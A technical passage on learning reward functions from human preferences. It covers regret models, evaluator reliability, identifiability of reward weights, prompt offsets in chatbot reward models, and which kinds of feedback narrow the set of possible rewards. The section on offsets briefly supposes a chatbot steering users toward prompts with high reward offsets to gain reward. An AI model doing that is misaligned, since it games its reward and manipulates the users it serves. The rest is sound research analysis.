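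Because the subjects had learned the true rewards, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every fragment. They measured each model's fit by its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the answers people actually gave. The loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual answer, so the regret model fitted better, but neither model predicted individual answers with much confidence.

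The researchers also learned rewards from the answers. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With larger sets, both models always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return model's performance, and without that batch the model did worse than driving at random.

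The experiment provides good evidence that people care about where a fragment starts and ends, because preferences still correlated with the change in state value among pairs with the same difference in partial return. But it can't show whether people judge decisions separately from luck, because each of the van's moves had only one possible outcome. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues distinguish regret from a "change in expected return" model, which counts a foolish gamble that succeeds as a good fragment, but the two models are identical when outcomes are certain.

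### Does the evaluator know the best behaviour?

The main objection to the regret model is that evaluators can't judge departures from optimal behaviour unless they know what optimal behaviour is. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The evaluator wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers a move to the left. An analyst who assumes the regret model and knows the real layout will infer that something valuable is on the left. The analyst could infer the right reward by calculating regret from the evaluator's mistaken belief, but would have to know about that belief.

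In their own model, introduced in the previous section, the analyst learns both the reward and the evaluator's estimate of future reward, so the estimate can account for the false belief without distorting the reward. The model also works if people compare only partial returns, since the estimate can then be zero everywhere. The drawback is that the analyst has a second unknown function to learn. *SP3O* (2026) also treats knowledge of the advantage as the regret model's main assumption, and proposes a compromise between regret and partial return.

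People may also consider the robot's limitations. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy that the evaluator expects the trained agent to follow. For example, a short route along a cliff is best for a perfect driver but not for a clumsy one. In an experiment, some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well and others watched it crash. Everyone then compared faster driving with more cautious driving. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015, 46 people in each group), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. If the effect is real, two people with the same reward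 function can give different answers because they expect the car to drive differently.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption will be less accurate where evaluators have less expertise, but reply that learning from demonstrations usually relies on a similar assumption, that the demonstrator acts more or less optimally. They also designed the delivery game so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find, and regret still predicted the answers better. This supports the regret model for tasks that people roughly understand, but is less reassuring for tasks they can't do well, because the top-ranked fragments will be those the evaluator believes to be optimal.

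Regret is also hard for the analyst to compute, because it requires finding the optimal behaviour for every candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximated it using a stored set of policies, and note that research on learning from demonstrations made progress despite similar computational demands. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method that avoids the calculation by learning a policy directly from regret-based preferences.

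Another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained groups of ten people to judge by partial return or by regret, and each group's answers moved significantly towards the model it had learned. When other trainees had to apply their training to a new game, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them out. Rewording the question helped only in some settings.

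### How reliable the evaluator is

As the previous section explained, an unknown reliability coefficient β leaves the scale of the reward undetermined, because the human's choices reveal only the product of β and the gap in return. The same applies to gaps in regret. The scale doesn't matter when the robot simply maximises the learned reward, but it does when the reward is weighed against something else, such as the penalty that chatbot training usually includes for moving too far from the original model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the standard solution, in which the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to the original probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ the strength of the penalty. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another and λ = 1, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7. If the analyst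 had assumed half the reliability, the gap would be 2 and the factor about 7.4. The preferences are consistent with both, so developers have to choose the scale or the penalty on other grounds.

Evaluators who differ in reliability (β) create a further problem. Suppose Ann has β = 1 and compares walks A and B from the park, with a true gap of 2, while Ben has β = 0.5 and compares A and D, with a true gap of 3.5. Ann picks A 88% of the time and Ben 85%. An analyst who treats them alike will conclude that D is slightly better than B, when it is in fact much worse. If Ben also compares A and B, he will pick A only 73% of the time. This implies that β times the gap is 1 for Ben, half of Ann's value, so the analyst can double all of Ben's values to put them on Ann's scale.

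*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* states this requirement as a theorem with two conditions. First, a chain of comparisons must link every trajectory to every other. Second, a chain of shared questions must link all the experts. Two experts share a question if both judged the same pair of trajectories and the two trajectories have different returns. Experts with β = 0 answer at random, so they don't count for either condition. If both conditions hold, the answers determine the trajectories' returns up to a constant and a scale factor, and the experts' reliabilities up to the inverse of that factor.

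The factor can be negative, in which case reliable experts are treated as giving reversed answers and the worst trajectories are ranked best. The paper's algorithm avoids this by starting with zero reward and equal trust in every expert, so that the majority sets the initial direction. In simulations, it found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one who systematically gave reversed answers, but never with one reliable expert and three reversed ones. The algorithm therefore depends on an honest majority, which the comparisons can't confirm. The paper's robot experiments also gave each expert a separate set of pairs, a case the theorem doesn't cover. A shared reward network still links the experts during training, but the paper explicitly says that this doesn't establish identifiability.

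### People who want different things

So far we have assumed that everyone shares one reward function. Now suppose that 88% of answers favour walk A over walk B, but each answer comes from a different, anonymous person. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a shared reward function, A's reward is 2 higher than B's. But perhaps 88% of people always choose A, however slightly they prefer it, and 12% always choose B, however strongly they prefer it. The percentage then measures the sizes of the two groups, not how strongly anyone prefers either walk.

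Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such data leave open. For each question they define three quantities: the average preference μ, from −1 to 1; the lasting disagreement τ, which is the variance between people's own average answers; and the share α of people's responses that would have been a tie or a refusal if the form had allowed it. They assume that forced answers in such cases are fair coin tosses. The share of answers for the first option is then (1 + μ)/2, which determines μ, but the other two can take any non-negative values with

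α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

An even split, with μ = 0, could come from people who all answer at random, from two equal groups that always give opposite answers, or from people who have no preference. An engineer might want to average out the noise in the first case, build personalised robots in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

Two changes to the survey would distinguish these cases. The first is to ask each person the same question twice, which determines τ if the person's errors on the two occasions are independent. τ is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers. For example, if half the people always choose one option and the other half always choose the other, two different people disagree half the time and nobody changes their answer, so τ = 1. The second change is to add an option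 to abstain, which measures α directly.

This measures how much people differ on one question, but not how their opinions on different questions are related. Raheja and Pochhi's survey reports a result that pairwise choices can't identify the distribution of hidden annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more options.

One person can also have conflicting values, such as speed and safety. Drago and colleagues let the evaluator call two trajectories "incomparable" as well as better, worse or equal. In their model, this answer becomes more likely as the trajectories' advantages on different objectives diverge. The analyst learns a separate reward for each objective, but must know the number of objectives in advance. Ordinary methods discard such answers or force a choice, and so lose the information about where the objectives conflict.

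### Measuring the strength of a preference

Because the frequency of mistakes is a fragile measure of preference strength, a second measure would help. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, or agreement between annotators, to rank comparisons by strength. Some people are faster than others, so the method ranks comparisons only within similar groups, such as the answers of one person. It then looks for a reward function where the differences in reward between the two options in each comparison follow the same order.

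Hard preferences lack this information in the footbridge example. If crossing the open bridge is worth 3, the gap between crossing and the safe route is 2, and the gap between the safe route and a closed bridge is 1. If crossing is worth 1.2, the first gap is only 0.2. With even odds of finding the bridge open, the robot should take the shortcut whenever the first gap is larger, so it is enough to know which of the two questions the evaluator answered faster. The paper notes that, in general, rankings of comparisons identify the utility function up to a linear transformation under reasonable assumptions.

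In tests with simulated response times, the method performed as well as the ordinary Bradley-Terry approach while using 61% to 83% as much data. It assumes that stronger preferences produce faster answers within each group, but it needs no exact formula for this relationship. If people also take longer over recordings that are hard to follow, the analyst has to group the comparisons by difficulty as well.

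### When no reward function fits

Sometimes no reward function reproduces the choice probabilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley-Terry model fits only if we can assign each option a positive number so that the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their numbers. Suppose three equally large groups rank three walks as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three numbers can produce this cycle, although each person's ranking is consistent.

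Standard training still produces an answer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with unlimited data it finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data set. If the three pairs are equally common, all three walks get the same score. If the comparison of A with B is eight times as common as each of the others, A gets the highest score, followed by C and then B. The fitted model then predicts that 43% of people prefer C to A, when the true figure is 67%. If B and C were the common pair, B would get the highest score. The learned reward therefore depends on how often the engineer asked about each pair, and collecting more data in the same proportions will not change it.

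A perfect fit to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't guarantee that the scores reflect anyone's values. Suppose an engineer builds a data set without any human judgments, taking the "good" answers from a strong language model and the "bad" ones, independently, from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues show that such data always fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. An answer's score is the logarithm of its probability under the strong model divided by its probability under the weak one.

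## When observed feature differences determine the reward weights

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, and the analyst has repeated each comparison often enough to know the exact choice probability. Each comparison then gives one linear equation in the weights, and the weights are identifiable if the equations have only one solution.

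### The span condition

Take m comparisons and p features. For comparison i, let xᵢ be the feature difference and Pᵢ the probability that the evaluator picks the first trajectory. As we have seen, the gap in returns is then

xᵢ · w = ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)).

The right-hand side is the log odds of the choice. If we stack the feature differences as the rows of a matrix X, and the log odds in a vector ℓ, the m equations become

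Xw = ℓ.

The answers therefore determine Xw but nothing more about w, because the choice probabilities depend on w only through Xw. If a second weight vector w′ gives the same probabilities, then Xw′ = Xw, so X(w′ − w) = 0. Conversely, if Xu = 0, then w + u gives the same probabilities as w. The feasible set is therefore the set of all w + u with Xu = 0. These vectors u are the undetermined directions, and each is perpendicular to all the judged feature differences.

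If the rows of X span the whole p-dimensional space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the weights are unique. Otherwise, at least one direction is undetermined. The weights are therefore identifiable exactly when the rank of X (the number of linearly independent rows) is p, which requires at least p comparisons. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves this condition for a broader model, in which people compare two items only on the features that stand out in that pair. Each row then contains only the features the person considered, so a feature that never stands out has an undetermined weight even if the items differ in it.

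The same reasoning tells us which new comparisons the analyst can predict. Let d be the feature difference of a pair that nobody has judged. If d lies in the span of the rows, we can write it as c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ, and its log odds are c₁ℓ₁ + … + cₘℓₘ. The analyst can calculate this number even if some of the weights are unknown. If d lies outside the span, we can split it into a part inside the span and a nonzero remainder u that is perpendicular to it. Then Xu = 0, so w + tu is feasible for every number t. But the predicted log odds are

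d · (w + tu) = d · w + t|u|²,

which can take any value as t varies. The earlier answers are therefore consistent with every probability between 0 and 1 for the new comparison. Unless the analyst knows something else about the weights, the prediction is either exact or impossible.

### Solving for the park weights

The table applies this to the walks in the park. The last column gives the rank of X after each comparison.

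| Comparison | Feature difference | Probability of first | Log odds | What it adds | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | (2, −2, 0) | 0.881 | 2 | grass − gravel = 1 | 1 |
| A with C | (1, −1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | nothing | 1 |
| A with E | (2, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | grass = 0.5, so gravel = −0.5 | 2 |
| C with D | (0, 1, −1) | 0.924 | 2.5 | water = −3 | 3 |

Walks A, B and C differ only in how many steps are on grass rather than gravel, so all their feature differences are multiples of (1, −1, 0). The first comparison shows that a step on grass is worth 1 more than a step on gravel. Comparing A with C adds a row to the matrix, but that row is half the first one, so the analyst could have predicted the answer.

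At this stage, the weights are still undetermined in two independent directions. One changes the weight of water. The other adds the same amount to the weights of grass and gravel, which doesn't affect the comparisons because A, B and C all have four steps. This is the constant per step that comparisons of equally long fragments can't determine. Walk E has only two steps, so comparing it with A determines the weights of grass and gravel separately.

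The weight of water could still be any number, but the analyst can already predict some comparisons that involve water. Walk F, for example, has one step on grass, two on gravel and one in the water. D and F differ by (1, −1, 0), so the evaluator should prefer D 73% of the time, whatever water's weight is. The analyst can't predict a comparison between walks with different amounts of water, such as C and D. Once the evaluator has judged that pair, the log odds of 2.5 equal the gravel weight minus the water weight, so the water weight must be −3. The rank is now 3, so no direction is left undetermined.

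An analyst who stopped before the last comparison might still report a weight for water. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, describe choosing one member of the feasible set when the data don't identify the weights, by removing any component along the undetermined directions. The result reproduces all the observed probabilities. In the park it gives water a weight of 0, whether the true weight is −3 or −300. A reader who sees fitted weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 can't tell that the data determined only the first two and that the 0 was set by convention.

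### The environment limits the span

The available feature differences depend partly on the robot's environment. For example, feedback in a park without water can't determine the weight of water. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If a second environment allows a feature difference outside the span of those in the first, then some wrong weight vector is consistent with all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

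We can construct the wrong weights by taking a feature difference available only in the second environment, removing the part that lies in the span of the first environment's feature differences, and adding a multiple of the remainder to the true weights. Nobody can detect this change in the first environment, but a large enough multiple reverses a preference in the second. In the robot example, raising the water weight by more than 2.5 makes D look better than C.

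Even when the environment contains the relevant feature, the trajectories chosen for comparison may not differ in it. Larian and colleagues also ran simulations in a grid world with lava and found that many comparisons of randomly sampled trajectories were uninformative, because the two trajectories rarely differed in their contact with lava.

### How a few trajectories can settle many states

If the reward of a step depends only on the ground where it lands, three weights replace the 40,000 separate rewards in the 100-square park. The three informative comparisons in the table are then enough to calculate the reward of any step, including steps onto squares that no recorded walk has reached. For example, a step onto gravel in a far corner has a reward of −0.5 because steps onto gravel elsewhere do. This inference fails if the gravel in that corner is sharper and the features don't record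 the difference.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) express the requirement in terms of trajectories instead of comparisons. They study how to learn rewards that represent human values, such as sustainability when choosing a driving route. Their evaluators rate the strength of each preference from 0 to 1. This number serves as the Bradley-Terry probability, so evaluators don't have to answer the same question many times.

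Their result concerns p + 1 trajectories, where p is the number of features. Write the feature count of each trajectory as a row and add a 1 at the end. If the resulting matrix has rank p + 1, comparisons among these trajectories determine a linear reward exactly. With three features, four walks are enough, for example A, B, E and D:

| Walk | Grass | Gravel | Water | Added column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
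| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This matrix has rank 4. If C replaces E, the rank drops to 3, because the row for C is the average of the rows for A and B.

The column of ones is added because comparisons reveal returns only up to a constant. Suppose two weight vectors give the same answers and differ by v. Adding v to the weights must then change the returns of all four walks by the same amount K. If K were not zero, some combination of the three feature columns would equal the column of ones, and the rank could not be 4. So K is zero, and because the feature columns are independent, v is zero too and the two weight vectors are the same. The result is equivalent to the span condition, since subtracting one trajectory's row from all the others leaves p feature differences with rank p.

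One of the paper's test cases is a simulated network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai. If a driver's reward were a weighted sum of three known features of each segment, such as fuel use, comfort and travel time, four well-chosen routes would in principle be enough to determine the reward for every segment. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that a real data set should be much larger, because the analyst usually doesn't know whether the reward is linear in the features or which trajectories to choose.

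Collecting more than the minimum number of comparisons also makes it possible to test the model. With exactly p independent comparisons, some weight vector will fit whatever the answers are, so a false assumption would go undetected. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a single scalar reward can fit the log odds if and only if they add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The walks meet this condition, since the log odds are 2 for A over B, −1 for B over C and −1 for C over A. Linear features impose a stricter test. If the log odds were instead 0.5 for A over C and 1.5 for C over B, the loop would still add up to zero, but no weights on grass and gravel could fit them, because both pairs have the same feature difference.

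An evaluator can pass such tests while judging the wrong thing. The same paper points out that a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers can behave exactly like a reward, adding up to zero around every loop, even though it is not what the person would value on reflection.

### Comparison graphs

Without features, each trajectory has its own return, and the return differences we can identify depend on which trajectories the comparisons connect. The comparison graph has a point for every trajectory and a line between any two that the evaluator has compared. If a chain of lines connects two trajectories, adding the log odds along the chain gives the difference between their returns. Otherwise, their returns could differ by any amount.

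*ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) gives the classical result that a Bradley-Terry model without features is identifiable if and only if its comparison graph is connected. This determines the returns only up to a common additive constant, which statisticians usually fix by convention. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), for example, requires the returns to sum to zero. With finitely many answers, a finite estimate also requires chains of wins in both directions between every pair of trajectories.

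Suppose the evaluator compares A with B and C with D, but never compares walks from different pairs. Without features, the analyst learns only that A's return is 2 higher than B's and that C's is 2.5 higher than D's. The returns of C and D could both be 100 higher without changing any answer.

When returns are computed from features, both pairs depend on the same weights. The first comparison shows that grass is worth 1 more than gravel, and the second shows that gravel is worth 2.5 more than water. A has one more step on grass and one fewer on gravel than C, so its return must be 1 higher. The analyst can place all four walks on one scale, although no chain of comparisons connects the two pairs. The weights are not fully identified, because all four walks have the same length and adding the same constant to every weight would change their returns equally.

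Li and Xu give the exact condition for identifying the weights when the graph has several unconnected groups. They use a matrix with one row per item, containing the item's features, and an extra column for each group, with a 1 for items in that group and a 0 for the rest. The weights are identifiable if and only if all the columns are linearly independent. If they aren't, some change in the weights shifts the rewards of all items within each group by the same amount, which doesn't affect comparisons within the groups. With a single group, the extra column is the column of ones used by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues.

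Their example has four items and two features. The evaluator compares an item with features (0, 0) only with one that has (1, 1), and an item with (0, 1) only with one that has (1, 0). The first comparison gives the sum of the two weights and the second gives their difference, so they determine both weights even though the comparison graph is in two pieces.

Feature differences can determine the reward weights only if the features account for the whole reward. Some models give each item its own free score in addition to the weighted features. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), these scores can absorb features that stay the same from one comparison to the next, so the analyst needs additional constraints to separate the two. In the park example, each walk would have an unexplained bonus that could offset any change in the weight of grass.

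### Reward offsets between prompts

The comparison graph for chatbot training data usually has many unconnected groups, because evaluators compare answers to the same prompt. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x. Adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the difference in reward between any two answers to that prompt, or any choice probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model's raw score is not an absolute measure of utility.

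A prompt plays the same role as a start state in the earlier results on potential shaping. In those results, the undetected constant had to be the same for all start states. But if an evaluator never compares answers to different prompts, each prompt has its own undetermined constant.

A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic or length, is the same for both answers and cancels out of the feature difference, so comparisons within prompts can't determine its weight. But an arithmetic error may appear in only one answer, so the analyst can learn from evaluators' choices how much it matters. If the reward depended only on known features that can differ between answers to the same prompt, with the same weights for every prompt, the analyst could place answers to different prompts on a common scale.

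Neural reward models usually have no such restriction. They process the prompt and the answer together, so a sufficiently flexible network can represent a different offset for each prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical results on graphs don't carry over directly, because a single network has to score all pairs of prompts and answers. In their work on response times, Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a data set that compares poems with poems and code with code. A model trained on it will score both a poem and a program, but no judgement in the data supports comparing the two.

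### When the offset matters

The offset is harmless when someone uses the reward model to choose the best of several answers to one prompt. It is also harmless in the standard form of chatbot training, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ). Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies this weight by exp(c(x)/λ) for every answer to the prompt, and this common factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

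An offset added to all of a prompt's scores does matter when a decision involves several prompts. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking prompt at 3 and 2, and two answers to a chemistry prompt at 1 and 0. A developer who wants to keep the best half of the data will keep the cooking answers. If 4 is added to the chemistry scores, the developer will keep the chemistry answers instead, even though no comparison within a prompt has changed. The same problem arises if the developer sends every answer below a fixed score to a human reviewer. It can also arise in long conversations if training adds up a separate reward for each turn, because a chatbot's early answers influence what the user asks next. The chatbot could then gain reward by steering the user towards prompts with high offsets.

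Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect on data selection. They used HelpSteer, a data set in which annotators rated the helpfulness of individual answers from 0 to 4, and trained small language models as reward models in three ways. All three versions learned how answers to the same prompt differed. The first also learned each prompt's average rating, the second learned averages shuffled among the prompts, and the third was given no averages. Each model then selected the top 30% of answers to 1,123 new prompts.

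With the larger of two model sizes, the answers selected by the first version had an average rating 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version without averages, and 0.111 points higher than those from the version with shuffled averages. Yet the version without averages ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3% for the first version). *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking reward models by their accuracy on new comparisons, among other things, but this check can't detect a bad offset if every comparison is between answers to the same prompt.

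A second experiment used six existing reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences. The researchers estimated each model's offset for a prompt from its average score on twelve separately generated answers, and subtracted that offset from the model's scores. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Answers selected using the original scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

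The offsets therefore contained useful information, even in models whose training objective didn't determine them. This is plausibly because the networks learn general signs of a good answer and apply them to every prompt, much as shared weights connect separate groups of walks. But the comparisons don't guarantee this, and the offsets were far from ideal. Distributing the selected answers better across prompts could have raised the average rating by another 0.36 to 0.48 points without changing any ranking within a prompt. After that, perfect rankings within prompts would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 points. The practical value of these gains is less clear, since a preliminary test found no difference between language models fine-tuned on data selected with and without the offsets.

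To determine the offsets, developers need feedback that connects the prompts. One comparison between answers to two different prompts links them, so a thousand prompts require at least 999 such comparisons if nothing else connects them. But evaluators may not know what it means for a poem to be better than a program. Rating each answer separately avoids this question, but it puts answers on a common scale only if annotators apply the same standard to every prompt. About a quarter of the variation in ratings was between prompts in HelpSteer, but almost none was in HelpSteer2, a later data set. HelpSteer2's annotators may have judged each answer relative to what its prompt allowed, but the two data sets also differ in their annotators, rating procedures and sources of answers, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate these explanations.

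## How hard preferences and other feedback cut down the set of possible rewards

The equations in the previous section rely on exact choice probabilities. A hard preference gives only an inequality, x · w > 0, where x is the preferred trajectory's features minus the other's. The weights w for which x · w = 0 form a plane through the origin, and the true weights must lie on the side x points toward.

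### Half-spaces and cones

The table shows what four judgements by a noiseless evaluator imply about the robot's weights.

| Judgement | Feature difference | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | (2, −2, 0) | grass > gravel |
| A over E | (2, 0, 0) | grass > 0 |
| C over D | (0, 1, −1) | gravel > water |
| C tied with E | (1, 1, 0) | grass = −gravel |

Each of the first three judgements restricts the weights to a half-space, and the feasible set is the overlap of these half-spaces. Multiplying the weights by a positive number never moves them across a plane through the origin, so the feasible set is a cone with its tip at the origin. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe the same geometry for rewards without features. Every combination of state, action and time step then has its own axis, and each hard preference still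 restricts the reward to a half-space.

Any weights less than 0.5 away from the true weights of (0.5, −0.5, −3) would produce the same three strict preferences. For each preference, dividing the gap in returns by the length of the feature difference gives the distance from the true weights to the plane where the two walks have equal returns. This distance is about 0.7 for A over B, 0.5 for A over E and 1.8 for C over D. Any finite number of strict preferences leaves a ball of such weights around the true ones, because the true weights are a positive distance from each plane and the smallest of these distances is still positive. With two or more features, the ball contains weight vectors that point in other directions, so finitely many strict preferences can't determine the weights even up to scale. If the park has a finite number of walks, the evaluator will eventually have judged every pair,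 and repeating the questions adds no information.

A tie is more informative because it places the weights on the plane itself. Together, the four judgements leave the weights (a, −a, x), where a is positive and x is below −a. Water is therefore worse than gravel, but it could be slightly worse or a thousand times worse. A second tie could settle this. A walk with seven steps on grass, one on gravel and one in water has a return of 0, the same as C. If the evaluator reports this tie, then 6a + x = 0, so water is exactly six times as bad as gravel and only the scale is unknown. In general, determining the weights of p features up to scale requires p − 1 independent ties, plus one strict preference to choose between the two opposite directions that remain.

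Exact ties are rare, though, and people who call two walks equal may only mean that they can't see much difference. In that case, their answer narrows the possible weights to a slab between two parallel planes, and an analyst who treats the answer as an equation will probably exclude the true weights.

Not knowing how bad water is can lead the robot to the wrong walk when it has to choose between B and D. If grass is worth 0.5 and gravel −0.5, water weights of −3 and −1 both fit all four judgements. B is better if water is worth −3 (a total of −1 against −2.5), but D is better if water is worth −1 (−0.5 against −1). With exact probabilities, the analyst could have predicted this comparison, because the judged feature differences span all three dimensions. Hard preferences support fewer predictions, because a new preference follows from earlier strict ones only if we can build its feature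 difference from theirs using coefficients that are zero or positive. For example, A over D follows from A over B and C over D, because (1, 0, −1) = ½(2, −2, 0) + (0, 1, −1). To build the feature difference for B over D, we would have to subtract the feature difference of one of the strict preferences, which works only if we know the size of its reward gap.

### Behavioural equivalence classes

People can also convey what they want by showing the robot what to do. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the behavioural equivalence class of a policy as the set of all weights under which that policy is optimal. To describe this set, let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted feature count from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A result by Ng and Russell implies that the policy is optimal if and only if

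w · [μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)] ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that the policy takes there, and every alternative b. Each inequality is a half-space, so the class is again a cone. It includes its boundary, because an optimal action may tie with another.

If the robot can choose among the five walks and takes A, the class contains all weights for which grass is worth at least 0, at least as much as gravel and at least as much as water. The water weight could be −3 or −300. It could also be +0.2, since D's return would then be 0.7, less than A's return of 1. These differences don't matter as long as the robot has the same five options.

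A learner loses nothing by using weights from this class that lie inside the cone, but it can get a lower return by using weights on the boundary. The weights (0, 0, −1), for instance, make A, B, C and E equally good, so a robot using them could take B and get a return 2 lower than A's under the true weights. Brown and Niekum say that a learner loses nothing with any weights from this class unless they give every state the same reward, but that exception doesn't cover this case.

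A demonstration usually narrows the set less than the whole policy would, because it provides inequalities only for the states it visits. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six white and grey cells. The full policy shows that both colours have negative weights and that grey is bad enough to justify a detour. A demonstration from one starting cell doesn't rule out that the colours are equally bad, but one from the top right cell, where the robot has to take the detour, is as informative as the whole policy. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses these half-spaces in reverse, to choose demonstrations that help people understand a robot's policy.

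### Turning other feedback into inequalities

Larian and colleagues extend the concept to any mixture of feedback. Their generalised behavioural equivalence class contains every weight vector w with w · ΔΦ ≥ 0 for every feature difference ΔΦ that the feedback implies. They assume that the person giving feedback makes no errors. The next table applies their approach to the park.

| Feedback | Example | Constraint |
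|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The person prefers C to D | gravel ≥ water |
| Correction | The robot sets out on B and the person redirects it onto A | grass ≥ gravel |
| Emergency stop | The robot is on D and the person stops it just before the water | gravel ≥ water |
| Demonstration | The person guides the robot along A | grass ≥ gravel, grass ≥ 0, grass ≥ water |

A correction amounts to a comparison between the new trajectory and the one the robot had planned. For an emergency stop, suppose walk D crosses two squares of grass and one of gravel before it reaches the water, and the robot is halted on the gravel. Larian and colleagues assume that a halted robot stays where it is for the rest of the episode, so it spends the last step on gravel. The halted walk has the feature count (2, 2, 0), the same as C, so the stop gives the same inequality as preferring C to D. If we assumed instead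 that the walk ended at the stop, we would learn only that water is worth no more than zero. A demonstration gives several inequalities at once, because it implies that the chosen walk is at least as good as every alternative.

### Which feedback narrows the set most

Larian and colleagues measured the remaining ambiguity by the volume of the feasible set. They counted only weight vectors with a length of at most 1, because a cone that isn't flat otherwise has infinite volume. They compared the four kinds of feedback in a small grid world with two features, where the feasible set is a wedge of a disc. With five randomly chosen pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest wedge, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. The order was the same for every number of pieces they tried between 1 and 20, although comparisons came close to demonstrations from about 15 onwards.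 With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest wedge, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

Demonstrations narrow the set of possible rewards quickly at first because each one provides many inequalities, but every inequality ranks an optimal trajectory above another. Repeatedly demonstrating the same trajectory won't teach the robot which of two worse trajectories is better. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, so new ones continue to narrow the set. Corrections can rank only trajectories that start in the same state. An emergency stop compares a trajectory with a shortened version of itself, so it provides no information about features that don't occur on that trajectory.

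How the types of feedback rank depends on the environment. In the grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that the robot learned better behaviour from randomly chosen emergency stops than from random comparisons, which were often uninformative. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, which was by far the worst thing it could do.

A count of the pieces of feedback also leaves out how much work each one takes. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) point out that high-quality demonstrations are hard to get in robotics, and that learning from comparisons alone is very inefficient because each answer is binary, so they combine the two. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) adds that the robot should take the demonstrations into account before choosing which comparisons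 to ask for.

In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues add comparisons as extra linear constraints on the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere still satisfies all the constraints, so they need a rule for avoiding it. One option is to choose the feasible reward under which the expert outperforms a policy that acts at random by the most.

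### Are comparisons always strictly better?

Larian and colleagues state in three propositions that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. This fails for demonstrations and corrections if the robot can take only walks A and B. The only possible comparison shows that grass is worth at least as much as gravel, and so do a demonstration of A and a correction from B to A. All three kinds of feedback therefore leave the same set.

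The paper's appendix rules out such cases by assuming that some comparison excludes a positive volume of weights that the other kind of feedback allows. The strict inequality follows immediately from this assumption, so the propositions' main contribution is to show that the set left by comparisons lies inside the sets left by the other kinds of feedback. For demonstrations, adding walk D to the park satisfies the assumption, because a demonstration of A doesn't show whether B is better than D. For corrections, the assumption holds only if the robot has at least two possible starting states. If every walk starts at the gate, the person can express any comparison as a correction, so the two kinds of feedback are equally informative.

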